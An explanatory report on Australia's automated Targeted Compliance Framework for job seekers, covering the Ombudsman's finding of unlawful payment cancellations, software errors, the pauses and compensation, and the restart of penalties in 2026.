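# Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework: unlawful welfare payment cancellations and automated decisions after Robodebt

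## How does the Targeted Compliance Framework turn a missed appointment into a lost payment?

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the Australian government cancelled the income support of 964 job seekers without making a decision the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found those cancellations unlawful. The payment these people lost is below the poverty line for a single adult. The cancellations continued for a year after a royal commission condemned Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme.

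The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), the rules and software that have recorded missed obligations and applied payment penalties to Australian job seekers since 1 July 2018. Most of these job seekers receive JobSeeker Payment, the main income support for working-age adults without a job. The Ombudsman reported that in August 2025 the payment ranged from $715.10 a fortnight for a person with a partner to $836.50 for certain single people, such as those with very little capacity to work. A few exceptional cases received a higher rate. Research by the University of New South Wales and the Australian Council of Social Service put the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight.

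In return for payment, many recipients must complete tasks that the government calls mutual obligations. They agree to a Job Plan that lists their tasks, apply for a set number of jobs, and attend appointments and interviews. The TCF enforces these obligations. According to the Department of Social Services' *3.11.13 Consequences for not meeting mutual obligation requirements*, part of the official guide for decision-makers, a brief hold on payment is meant to get people who miss the occasional task to resume their obligations, while people who "persistently and deliberately" fail to meet them face losing money. Under the same guidance, the TCF covers some recipients of Youth Allowance, Parenting Payment and Special Benefit, but not people in the separate employment program for remote Australia.

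Under Robodebt, by contrast, the government used automated income averaging to raise debts against welfare recipients. This method spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across fortnights and treated the result as what the person had actually earned. The debts were unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in July 2023. The commission, as quoted by the Ombudsman, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

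### Who does what

Three kinds of organisation run the TCF. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, its policy and its main IT system. Services Australia, which pays income support through Centrelink, uses delegated powers to decide whether to reduce or cancel payments. Providers, the contracted employment services organisations that set job seekers' tasks, handle most of the daily contact with them.

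The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) lists the decisions that providers make. They are responsible for the Job Plan, judge whether a person had a valid reason for missing a task, record demerits, suspend payments and set the terms for lifting a suspension. The provider that helps a person find work therefore also enforces that person's compliance. In May 2025, about 699,000 people were in Workforce Australia, the main employment program. About 29 per cent of them used its online service and dealt with DEWR's Digital Services Contact Centre instead of a provider.

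### One missed appointment

Job seekers generally have to record their own attendance, so the process can start either when a provider records that a person missed an appointment or when there is no entry for it. The person then gets a message and has five business days of "resolution time" (two before October 2024) to give a valid reason or re-engage, for instance by attending a new appointment.

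Under the rules in the Department of Social Services' *3.11.13.40 Suspensions, demerits & reconnection*, a valid reason prevents a demerit, and re-engaging in time prevents a suspension. A person who oversleeps but comes in two days later keeps the payment but still gets a demerit. In one of the guide's examples, Ben has a car crash on the way to a compulsory activity and rings his provider within the five days, so he gets neither a demerit nor a suspension. In another, Jenny sleeps in and contacts her provider only several days later. She gets a demerit, and her payment stays on hold until she attends the rebooked appointment.

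A suspended person receives a reconnection requirement, usually a new appointment or a phone call, and gets back pay for the whole period after meeting it, though a financial penalty, discussed below, can reduce that amount. Even with back pay, a fortnight's delay is hard on someone with no savings. A person who neither reconnects nor gives a valid reason within four weeks of the notice can lose the payment altogether under section 42AM of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999.

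This is the short route from a missed appointment to a lost payment. Services Australia tells job seekers that such a cancellation can happen in any zone, including to people with no demerits. In a worked example from the agency's staff instructions, *Re-engaging job seekers*, a job seeker misses a provider appointment on 4 May 2022. The payment is suspended on 11 May and cancelled on 2 June, 29 days after the appointment and 22 days after the suspension. On 9 June the job seeker makes contact and explains that they had been sick with COVID-19 and had uploaded a medical certificate on the day of the appointment.

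### Eight failures

The word "targeted" refers to the long route, which has three zones. The Ombudsman describes these zones as communication tools that show people how close they are to a penalty.

Everyone starts in the Green Zone with no demerits. The first demerit moves a person into the Warning Zone. After three, the provider (or the contact centre, for online users) holds a capability interview, which is supposed to establish whether the tasks in the Job Plan suit the person's circumstances. If they don't, the person returns to the Green Zone with no demerits and the provider negotiates a new plan. Otherwise, the person stays in the Warning Zone with three demerits. At five demerits, Services Australia checks again in a capability assessment, with the same result if the plan is unsuitable. If it finds the person capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. Missing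 a job interview, or behaving badly in one, triggers the next of these two checks early, regardless of the demerit count.

In the Penalty Zone there are no more demerits, only money. The Department of Social Services' *3.11.13.50 Financial penalties* gives the scale:

- for the first failure, half of that fortnight's payment, or one week's money;
- for the second, the whole fortnight's payment;
- for the third, cancellation, four weeks without payment, and a new claim.

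DEWR says in *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* that cancellation usually comes at the eighth failure. The eight failures consist of five demerits and three penalties.

A person leaves the Warning Zone after six "active" months of full compliance, and the Penalty Zone after three. These periods are counted as 182 and 91 days, excluding any time when the person was exempt from obligations or serving a penalty but including time off payment because of a job. In the Warning Zone, each demerit expires after six active months. In the Penalty Zone, every new failure restarts the count. In the guide's example, Annika enters the Penalty Zone on 19 September 2018 and would have left it on 19 December. She misses a work placement on 1 October and falls short on her job search on 15 November, which moves her release first to 7 January and then to 28 February 2019.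 A person whose payment is cancelled and who reclaims within three active months returns to the start of the Penalty Zone, where the next failure again costs half a fortnight's payment.

How well the two checks protect a forgetful or unwell person from penalties depends heavily on what Services Australia's officers know. The Ombudsman watched interviews and found that providers had often recorded only minimal, generic background, so the outcome depended mostly on how well job seekers could argue their own case to a stranger. DEWR's figures are consistent with this. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of Services Australia's findings that a person could not meet the requirements relied on newly disclosed information. This may show that the second check works, but it also means that the information was missing from the provider's records after five demerits and an interview.

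The Act allows penalties only for people who have "persistently committed" failures, and a ministerial instrument defines when that is so by reference to the demerits and the two checks. According to the Department of Social Services, neither a demerit nor a finding of capability is a decision under social security law. Both are "administrative mechanisms" that satisfy a later decision-maker. In practice, a person who disputes a demerit must take it up with the provider and then with DEWR's phone line, because Services Australia cannot remove demerits, even though it relies on them when it cancels a payment.

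Once a person is in the Penalty Zone, a provider who finds no valid reason for a failure reports it to Services Australia, where an officer decides whether the person had a "reasonable excuse". Under the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, text as of October 2024), an excuse for a missed appointment counts only if the person gave notice of it beforehand or could not reasonably have been expected to. People in the Penalty Zone also lose the five days of grace, and their payments are suspended automatically. The Ombudsman recommended in December 2025 that the agencies review this. People can appeal against a penalty and get the money back if they win, but they go without it in the meantime.

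### What the penalties cost

A job seeker with a partner, on $715.10 a fortnight, loses $2,502.85, or seven weeks' income, by incurring all three penalties. The first costs $357.55 and the second $715.10. The third cancels the payment, and four weeks without it cost another $1,430.20. For someone on $836.50 a fortnight, the total is $2,927.75. Both totals use the August 2025 rates and are minimums, because payment does not restart automatically after the four weeks and the person has to claim again.

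The penalty applies to the whole payment, including any Rent Assistance, so supplements can increase the loss. It does not reduce Family Tax Benefit or a partner's payment. People with some earnings lose less because the income test comes first. For example, someone whose wages have cut the payment to $100 loses $50 at the first penalty.

### Four powers and a computer

The penalties for persistent failure are one of four ways the Act lets the government stop a job seeker's payment. The table shows how each one normally works. DEWR has paused most of them since 2024, and it currently returns people who reach the Penalty Zone to the Green Zone. Cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026.

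| Power | Trigger | Effect on the payment | Who decides | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42AF(2), persistent failures | A further failure in the Penalty Zone without a reasonable excuse | Loss of one week's payment, then two weeks', then cancellation and four weeks without pay | Services Australia | Keeps the demerit count; before the pause, cancelled the payment once an officer had recorded the third failure |
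| 42AM, failure to reconnect | No reconnection within four weeks of the notice | Cancellation at the end of the four weeks | Services Australia holds the delegated power; the provider sets the requirement | Sends the notice and calculates the four weeks; in 2024, also cancelled payments automatically |
| 42AG, work refusal | Refusing a suitable job, or accepting one and not starting | Suspension, or cancellation and four weeks without pay | Provider for suspension, Services Australia for cancellation | Sends the reconnection notice after a suspension |
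| 42AH, unemployment failure | Leaving a suitable job without good reason, or dismissal for misconduct | Cancellation, or no payment on a new claim, generally for four weeks | Services Australia | DEWR's public account describes no automated step |

The last two powers apply regardless of a person's zone. A single refusal of suitable work can lead to four weeks without payment, the same penalty as for an eighth missed task. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework update Participant fact sheet* (2026) explains that the suspension is based on whatever evidence the provider holds, though the provider must first try to contact the person and ask why. DEWR's page on unemployment failures shows that the power covering lost jobs also applies to new claimants, who then have to wait for their first payment.

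Under the other three sections, the Secretary of DEWR, or an officer using the Secretary's powers, "may" act. Under the October 2024 text of section 42AM, the Secretary "must" cancel the payment once the four weeks have run out, unless the Secretary has chosen an earlier day to end the suspension. DEWR's own page, *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks*, says instead that the payment "may be cancelled". The fixed four-week bar on payment that follows the other cancellations does not apply to this one, but by then the person has usually gone about four weeks without money anyway, and they get back pay only if they reconnect.

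The framework runs on what the Ombudsman calls a "predominately automated, large-scale IT system". The software counts demerits, compares dates, sends messages and applies consequences written into it in advance. It is rule-based automation, not machine learning, and does not learn from past cases or predict who will fail to comply. Simone Casey's *Another big little Targeted Compliance Framework crisis* similarly describes the TCF as a complex system of rules that runs largely on automated calculation of suspensions and demerits. Errors in such a system come from a rule, a date or a missing step, and the system repeats them in every case that meets the same conditions.

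Section 6A of the Act allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs, under the Secretary's control, to make any decision that the Secretary or another officer may make under social security law. A decision made by the program counts as the Secretary's own, so nobody can challenge a cancellation merely because a computer carried it out. But the conditions in the other sections still apply, and if one of them requires a judgement about a person's circumstances, a human officer has to make that judgement or the program has to allow for it.

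For persistent failures, a Services Australia officer considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse for the third failure in the Penalty Zone. If not, the officer recorded the failure, and the system automatically cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022, the Act required a penalty in these cases. Parliament then made the penalty discretionary by changing "must" to "may", but the system still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure.

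## Which cancellations were unlawful, and how many people lost payments?

The Ombudsman's findings that cancellations were unlawful all depend on that one-word change. DEWR agrees that the old wording of section 42AF(2) allowed no discretion and that the new wording, in force from 8 April 2022, does. The two conditions for a penalty, persistent failures and no reasonable excuse, stayed the same.

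From then on, even if the person had no excuse, the officer also had to decide whether taking the payment away was the right response. In the explanatory memorandum for the bill, the government said it wanted flexibility for cases where a penalty would "have no practical effect" or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". One example was a person who misses a morning appointment with a provider but turns up later the same day, which is still a failure but hardly warrants four weeks without income.

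### A discretion nobody exercised

Until April 2022 the software could lawfully cancel a payment as soon as an officer had rejected the recipient's excuse, because no further decision was required. After that, the law also required a discretionary decision about whether to cancel, but the same process continued without one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software gave officers no room to exercise this discretion, and that the officers themselves "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration".

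A person was therefore involved in each of these cancellations, so "automated decision" is a slightly misleading name for them. An officer dealt with the excuse and the computer cancelled the payment, but no one exercised the discretion that Parliament had placed between those steps. An officer who cancelled payments by hand without considering that discretion would also have broken the law. It is unsettled whether software could lawfully exercise this kind of discretion, and the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions advises agencies to get independent legal advice before they try. The TCF software exercised no discretion and continued to apply the 2018 rule.

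Officers did rule on people's excuses, well or badly, but a later step was missing. Casey instead describes the fault as a failure to consider properly whether people had reasonable excuses. The difference matters most to people with weak excuses, who lost the chance to argue that the penalty was out of proportion to what they had done.

Officers who used the discretion would presumably have cancelled some of these people's payments anyway. But after reviewing the records, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people by December 2025, the Ombudsman reported, so the failure to consider the discretion mattered. DEWR also became more definite that the decisions were unlawful. Its *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), delivered in February, said they "may not have been validly made". *An update on the Targeted Compliance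 Framework* (2025), which DEWR published in December, called them "unlawful payment cancellation decisions".

### How two agencies missed it

DEWR drafted the amendment believing it would change nothing in practice. It had some reason to think so, because officers sometimes reinstated a payment soon after cancelling it, when they accepted a late excuse, and the government wanted the law to support that practice. But the wording Parliament passed went much further. The two agencies updated the ministerial instrument on persistent failures but left the software and their other policies and procedures unchanged.

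DEWR's policy team told the Ombudsman that it had thought the lawyers knew how the process worked, including the automation. The lawyers had thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and they said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". So the lawyers, who were best placed to see the legal problem, did not ask about the software, and the policy team did not see the problem itself. The Ombudsman considered the lack of care worse because DEWR's IT staff had already found one error in the system in April 2020.

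Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill, described the change from "must" to "may" as added flexibility, and said it did not want to alter policies or processes at this stage. On 23 April Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on this and its other questions "critically important". After the agencies met on 27 April, DEWR repeated by email that the bill would support existing processes and said it understood that Services Australia had identified no impacts. It added that the agencies could reassess if any came up later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached its view, or of any further query from it. The bill entered Parliament on 27 May.

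The Ombudsman acknowledged that this was a small part of a large bill that officials were preparing quickly. That is a fair excuse for April 2021, but a weaker one for the ten months between the bill's introduction and its commencement, when either agency could have revisited the question.

Routine checks also missed the fault. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested the software against the Act. Software that follows outdated rules can pass DEWR's tests and still produce unlawful decisions. Services Australia had a quality-checking system that looked for decisions without support in legislation, but its staff assumed that the automated cancellations had that support. Its agreement with DEWR required only case studies of penalties, supplied on request. External lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while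 advising DEWR on another matter, and DEWR stopped these cancellations almost ten months later.

### Five software errors

The missing discretion resulted from the software's design rather than a bug. Between 2020 and 2024, DEWR also found five bugs, which the table lists based on accounts from the Ombudsman and DEWR.

| DEWR found it | What the software did | People affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
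| April 2020 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, from July 2018 | 1,165, together with the next error | August–September 2023 |
| June 2021 | Also kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, after policy changes in December 2020 | Included above | August–September 2023 |
| February 2024 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit that had helped put them there | 73 | April 2024 |
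| May 2024 | Moved people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished the capability assessment, from July 2018 | 88 | June 2024 |
| September 2024 | Counted the four weeks under section 42AM from the wrong notice, from December 2020 | Disputed (see below) | Before cancellations resumed in October 2026 |

The first four errors put or kept people in the Penalty Zone. According to DEWR, some people wrongly lost half or all of a fortnight's payment, and others had their payment cancelled and waited four weeks to get back on it.

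DEWR's IT staff found the main error in April 2020, less than two years after the framework began, although Casey writes that it ran undetected for five years. DEWR explained that officials had judged the effect as not severe because of the special arrangements during the pandemic, and they did not return to it. Morton quoted this explanation in *Ten dead after welfare glitch ignored by government*, a February 2025 Saturday Paper report based on documents released under freedom of information. DEWR established the real impact only in July 2023. Its repair included a fixed exit from the Penalty Zone after 91 days. The software had previously added days for things like investigations and exemptions.

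That repair caused the third error. People who successfully disputed a demerit that had put them in the Penalty Zone should have been let out, but the new code left them there. The 73 people affected incurred 99 wrongful penalties. The fourth error affected people who had five demerits and were waiting for their capability assessment. If the fifth demerit was removed in the meantime, the software moved them into the Penalty Zone, and they incurred penalties as a result. This bypassed a legal precondition, because under the ministerial instrument nobody can count as a persistent offender until the assessment has taken place.

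DEWR's counts for these four errors add up to 1,326 people. The number of wrongful penalties is less certain. Casey gives nearly 1,800, and Morton gives more than 3,400. Morton also reported that DEWR said in a September 2023 ministerial brief that it was investigating another 55 bugs that might affect payments. DEWR's early analysis suggested that most of them would have no significant impact on penalties.

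### The four-week clock

The fifth error concerned the short route to cancellation, which involves two notices. The job seeker learns of the failure from the first notice, which starts the resolution time. The second notice, which follows a suspension, sets the reconnection requirement. The software counted the four weeks from the first notice, but they should run from the second.

DEWR links the mistake to the introduction of resolution time in December 2020, which put a gap between the two notices, at the time two business days. The Ombudsman says job seekers lost two days, but some may have lost more. In the Services Australia staff example described earlier, the agency suspended a payment on 11 May 2022 and cancelled it on 2 June. Four weeks from the suspension would have ended on 8 June. If the second notice went out with the suspension, this job seeker lost six days.

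The missing days made no difference for most people, but someone who rang on one of those days should have got their payment back in full. Instead, it had been cancelled and they had to make a new claim.

Section 42AM permits this kind of cancellation only after four weeks have passed since the reconnection notice, so there was no power to cancel a payment earlier. The notices may also have been a problem. DEWR's Secretary told the Senate in February 2025 that people must be notified of both the reconnection requirement and the effect of not complying with it. DEWR's list of repairs includes sending reconnection notices "as intended" and explaining that effect in them. If the old notices were missing or incomplete, the four weeks may never have started, although DEWR describes the fault as one of timing.

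Both objections apply to very large numbers of cancellations. Economic Justice Australia, the national body for community legal centres that specialise in social security, estimates that there were about 310,000 cancellations under section 42AM. The Ombudsman noted concerns about this power and cited a September 2025 Guardian report that more than 300,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally.

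A rough calculation gives a similar result. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause, under the rules now returning. At that rate, there would have been about 300,000 cancellations from December 2020 to September 2024. However, one year's rate may not hold for a period that includes the pandemic, and the number of people could be lower because a person can lose a payment more than once.

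DEWR concedes the error but does not concede that everyone affected lost money. Its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says the cancellations "were generally being applied earlier than they should have been". The department looks at each person's circumstances, including whether they had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another payment. This is a reasonable way to measure loss, because someone who has started work has little reason to reconnect, and a few more days would not have changed that. Under section 42AM, the Secretary "must" also normally cancel once the four weeks are up, so many of these people would have lost their payments lawfully within days.

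If the argument is right, the financial harm was smaller, but that does not make an early cancellation lawful. The argument also leaves out the possible defect in the notices, which would affect more than the last few days. The 310,000 figure is therefore best read as an estimate of cancellations open to legal challenge, and probably far fewer people lost money because of the error. People who tried to reconnect in the missing days have the clearest claims, but DEWR gives no figure for them.

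Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reported that the government had invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation. DEWR's scheme is for cancellations, although the headline says suspensions. It also covers cancellations for refusing or losing work, so the 50,000 figure is not a count of the people affected by the timing error. An invitation does not guarantee payment.

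### Figures that do not belong together

DEWR and the Ombudsman agree that the missing discretion affected 985 decisions and 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The number of decisions is higher because some people had their payments cancelled more than once.

A further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under section 42AM after the Secretary had decided to pause cancellations. Adding them to the 964 gives the 1,009 that Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, used in a headline. The sum is correct, but the two groups' payments were cancelled under different powers and because of different failures.

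Community Legal Centres Australia's *Community legal centres join calls for immediate suspension of mutual obligations penalties* (2025) refers to at least 1,300 payments that the government may have illegally cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024 because of "IT glitches". This seems to combine the number of people affected by the Penalty Zone errors with the dates of the missing discretion. The 1,326 people in the first group and the 964 in the second cannot safely be added together, because someone whom the software kept too long in the Penalty Zone in 2022 could have received a third penalty there and would then belong to both groups.

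Another figure, 9,642, is a misreading of 964. In the Ombudsman's August 2025 report, footnote marker 2 comes directly after 964, and the two run together when the text is copied.

The figure of 10,000 is harder to assess. In March 2025, DEWR announced in its *Secretary’s statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews* that it had paused payment reductions and further kinds of cancellation. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) responded that at least 10,000 people "may have been subjected to" unlawful or invalid penalties or cancellations. Casey wrote that the total could exceed 10,000, depending on what the reviews found. Both figures covered people whose cases were in doubt, and nobody had yet found all of those decisions unlawful.

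DEWR has since accepted part of that doubt. Its compensation scheme covers cancellations made between April 2022 and December 2025 for refusing or losing work, which officers may have imposed without "appropriate discretion". But DEWR says it paused the reductions, the one- and two-week penalties, only as a precaution and does not consider the past decisions incorrect. That is hard to reconcile with section 42AF(2), which uses the same "may" for both reductions and cancellations. If officers imposed the smaller penalties without asking whether they were appropriate, the same objection applies. The Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness, however, covered only the cancellations.

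### Who lost their payments

The 964 people are everyone whose payments were cancelled for persistent failures over those 27 months, because the missing discretion affected every such cancellation. The Ombudsman found that 46 per cent of them were First Nations people, who made up on average 16 per cent of the people using providers under Workforce Australia. If the two percentages describe the same pool of job seekers, a First Nations person was about four and a half times as likely as other job seekers to lose a payment in this way.

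The software treated everyone alike at the last step, so the disparity must have arisen earlier. It could have come from who received demerits, whose excuses providers and officers accepted, or whom they judged capable of meeting the requirements. Morton quoted the head of Economic Justice Australia, who said that half of those affected by the penalties were young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander men. The Ombudsman's later figure covers First Nations people of all ages and both sexes, so the estimate of half was too high if it referred to the same group.

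About 24 per cent of the 964 people had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness, a cognitive impairment or a recent traumatic relationship breakdown. Normally, a provider and then Services Australia would both have judged these people capable of meeting their requirements. The true share is probably higher, because the Ombudsman found little background information in many providers' records.

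The gravest claim about the framework is also in Morton's article. In his account of the software errors, he reported that ten people died after the government wrongly cut off their income support, and that Services Australia "either cannot or will not say" whether suicide or destitution was the cause. DEWR told the newspaper that it had paid more than $1.2 million to people affected by the IT errors, and that its priorities included making sure that problems beyond people's control did not affect their payments. The reply, as Morton quoted it, does not address the deaths. The article gives neither dates nor causes of death, and a few people in a group of about 1,300 would die over several years in any case. There is no evidence so far that the errors caused the deaths. When asked, the Ombudsman's office said it might refer them to coroners or other authorities.

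## What did the government pause, repair and restart?

Outside lawyers questioned the missing discretion in September 2023, at least nine months before DEWR stopped any cancellations. The department then consulted advisers several times and received draft advice in March 2024. On 4 July 2024 Natalie James, then its Secretary, paused cancellations for persistent failures. If the 985 unlawful decisions were made at a steady rate over their 27 months, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice.

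An agency may reasonably want firm advice before it stops applying a penalty Parliament created. But DEWR could have reversed a precautionary pause at any time, whereas a person who lost a payment went without it for at least four weeks.

The department was also slow to tell anyone. It informed the Commonwealth Ombudsman in November and December 2024, and, according to DEWR, the Ombudsman announced an investigation on 4 February 2025. James made the pause public on 26 February, almost eight months after it began. A Services Australia letter of 7 February, obtained by the Ombudsman, still warned job seekers with two penalties that another failure might end their payment. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for providers or write to the people affected until June.

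### What stopped, and when

The pauses came in stages, and some have since ended.

| Penalty | Pause began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures, section 42AF(2) | 4 July 2024 | On hold, expected back in early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting, section 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment, section 42AF(2) | March 2025 | On hold, expected back in early 2027 |
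| Cancellation for losing a job, section 42AH | March 2025 | On hold, expected back in early 2027 |
| Suspension for refusing work, section 42AG | Unclear | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing work, section 42AG | Unclear | On hold, expected back in early 2027 |
| Suspension for other missed tasks | Never | Continues |

It is unclear whether cancellations for refusing work had stopped by August 2025. That month, James wrote in DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that all reductions and cancellations for mutual obligation failures were on hold. The Act deals with work refusals separately, so her statement may not have covered them. DEWR's compensation scheme includes cancellations for refusing work up to December 2025, so some may have continued until then. But the date is weak evidence, because the scheme also uses it for people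 who lost a job, and DEWR had paused those cancellations in March.

The Secretary's decision did not immediately change what the software did, which explains the 45 cancellations under section 42AM after the pause.

### Suspensions continued throughout

The first pause was in 2024, and much of the system never stopped, although Shepparton News reported in 2026 that it "has been paused since 2025". Providers kept recording demerits, and people who missed appointments or fell short on job applications still had their payments suspended. From October to December 2024, when both main kinds of cancellation were on hold, about 195,000 people had a payment suspended, or 30 per cent of those with obligations, according to the *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for DEWR. In August 2025 ACOSS was still putting the number at hundreds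 of thousands of people each quarter.

The pauses also left other grounds for cancellation in place. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who claimed JobSeeker Payment in June 2025. Services Australia granted the claim on 21 July, but he lost the payment two days later because he had not entered into a Job Plan within 28 days of an interview. That requirement is part of qualifying for the payment and is separate from the TCF's penalties. A tribunal decided his case on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the cancellation.

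### Deloitte's review

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine whether the IT system followed the department's policy and business rules, and whether those rules met legal requirements. Over six months, Deloitte evaluated the software's architecture and logic, read the legislation and DEWR's internal documents, and interviewed its technical, policy and assurance staff. It also compared the TCF with large compliance programs elsewhere. Deloitte did not work to Australian auditing and assurance standards, despite the title of its statement, and it gave no legal advice.

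Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the system's decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman summarised the review as finding that the software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law, and that current practices risked producing unlawful outcomes. The system had also become increasingly unstable. Deloitte confirmed that old design flaws and the unexpected effects of later changes had harmed job seekers. The botched repair that kept another 73 people in the Penalty Zone fits this description.

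According to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, Deloitte also compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and found that none of those four countries relied on high levels of automation. They used automation mostly for analysis, not enforcement.

The review that DEWR released in August 2025 cited some works that did not exist. Deloitte had used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in its work on the report, and it later refunded part of its fee. It corrected the references in versions dated 26 September, and DEWR published the corrected final report on 3 October. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), a letter to James dated 14 October, the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter does not mention AI. DEWR replaced the final report again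 on 3 February 2026, according to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings. This is probably right for the main findings about the software, which rest on the system's logic, DEWR's documents and interviews with DEWR staff rather than on academic literature. Those findings are also consistent with the bugs DEWR had found itself and with the Ombudsman's separate investigation. Each reference needs checking in the passages that do depend on legal or academic literature, and the international comparison has less independent support.

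The corrected statement gives a monthly average of 48,667 people suspended, which is the three-month total of 194,670 divided by four instead of three. The quarterly total is close to the figure of about 196,000 in the DEWR data that Deloitte reproduced.

DEWR also commissioned a legal review, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman says covered suspensions as well as reductions and cancellations. DEWR describes the review's subject on its website but not its conclusions, and does not appear to have published the review itself. This matters most for suspensions, because DEWR never stopped them and outsiders cannot check why it considers them lawful.

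### Paying people back

By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. At the August 2025 rates, four weeks of JobSeeker Payment was between $1,430 and $1,673 for most people. The average repayment therefore roughly replaced the income lost during the four-week bar and left little to compensate for other harm, such as the cost of a loan or a missed rent payment.

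DEWR decided to compensate only those whose payments would have continued if an officer had exercised the discretion properly. It argued that the government's scheme for defective administration requires an individual assessment of the harm each person suffered. This is a common way to work out a loss, but here it meant reconstructing, up to three years later, a judgement that nobody had made at the time, often from sparse provider records. DEWR did not recommend compensation for the other 313 people, though it let them send more information, and 54 had done so by December.

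The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, mainly because it put the work on the people the agencies had wronged. Anyone who disagreed with a refusal had to find old evidence, and anyone who wanted compensation for further losses had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not say when the cancellation had happened. Its final letter to people it had decided to compensate left out the amount, which Services Australia sent separately. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have asked people about all their losses, including stress and trauma, before deciding what to pay. If DEWR had acted on the first legal advice, people's memories and records would also have been fresher.

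In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. The wider compensation process, for which DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026, reflects some of them. DEWR uses its own data to identify the people most likely to be eligible and invites them in batches to claim for financial or non-financial loss. Others can apply without an invitation. People can now describe their losses before DEWR makes a decision, but they still have to make a claim to receive compensation.

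### How often providers were overruled

The Ombudsman's second report also examined the decisions that had put people at risk of cancellation. All 964 people had been with a provider when they lost their payments. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 per cent after talking to the job seeker. In about a fifth of the rejected cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another fifth, the person had been confused about the requirement and had, for instance, turned up at the wrong time or place. In 7 per cent, there had been no failure.

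Services Australia disagreed with providers even more often about what people could manage. From July to September 2024 it carried out 3,820 capability assessments of people with providers, and in 51 per cent it found that the person could not meet the requirements in their Job Plan. DEWR removed between 17 and 19 per cent of the failures it checked, including failures that had sent people into the Penalty Zone.

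These percentages come only from cases that had reached a review, so they do not measure the error rate for all demerits. Some of the reversals also depended on facts that the provider did not have. The errors that another DEWR review found in early 2024 are harder to excuse. In 54 per cent of the capability interviews it examined, the provider had not followed the correct procedure for updating a person's requirements after finding that the person could not meet them.

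The reversals also strengthen the argument against automatic suspension in the Penalty Zone. Services Australia rejected roughly 4,900 reported failures only after payments had stopped, so people with good excuses had to argue their case while they had no income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this pressure unfair and proposed giving people the usual five days before stopping their payments.

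DEWR's supervision of providers was weak. It first told the Ombudsman that it had an app that flagged suspicious behaviour, such as a provider backdating an appointment to record a demerit. It later said the app was unfinished and should start gathering data in late 2025. DEWR's rules also called for a performance rating of "moderate", which officially means that a provider is meeting expectations, when it lacked enough data on the provider.

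### The restart

In its December 2025 budget update, the government funded compensation and promised to involve people in key parts of decision-making. In August 2026, Simon Duggan, by then DEWR's Secretary, described the next steps in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The department and Services Australia had agreed on a protocol for their roles in drafting legislation. The protocol addresses the confusion behind the 2022 amendment. They were also testing and mapping the processes that could affect a person's payment.

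Duggan planned for cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work to resume on 26 October if testing and other checks succeeded. Both resumed that week, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

Refusing work can again lead to cancellation, even though DEWR has not yet resumed direct cancellations for it. Someone who turns down a suitable job and does not re-engage in time can have their payment suspended, and can then lose it under section 42AM if they do not reconnect within four weeks.

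Section 42AM was easier to repair than the powers still on hold. Its known faults concerned dates and notices, and the law normally requires cancellation once the four weeks have passed. The other powers require officers to exercise discretion. Shepparton News reported that Duggan told a Senate committee these powers needed "more substantive changes to IT systems, procedures and training for human decision makers".

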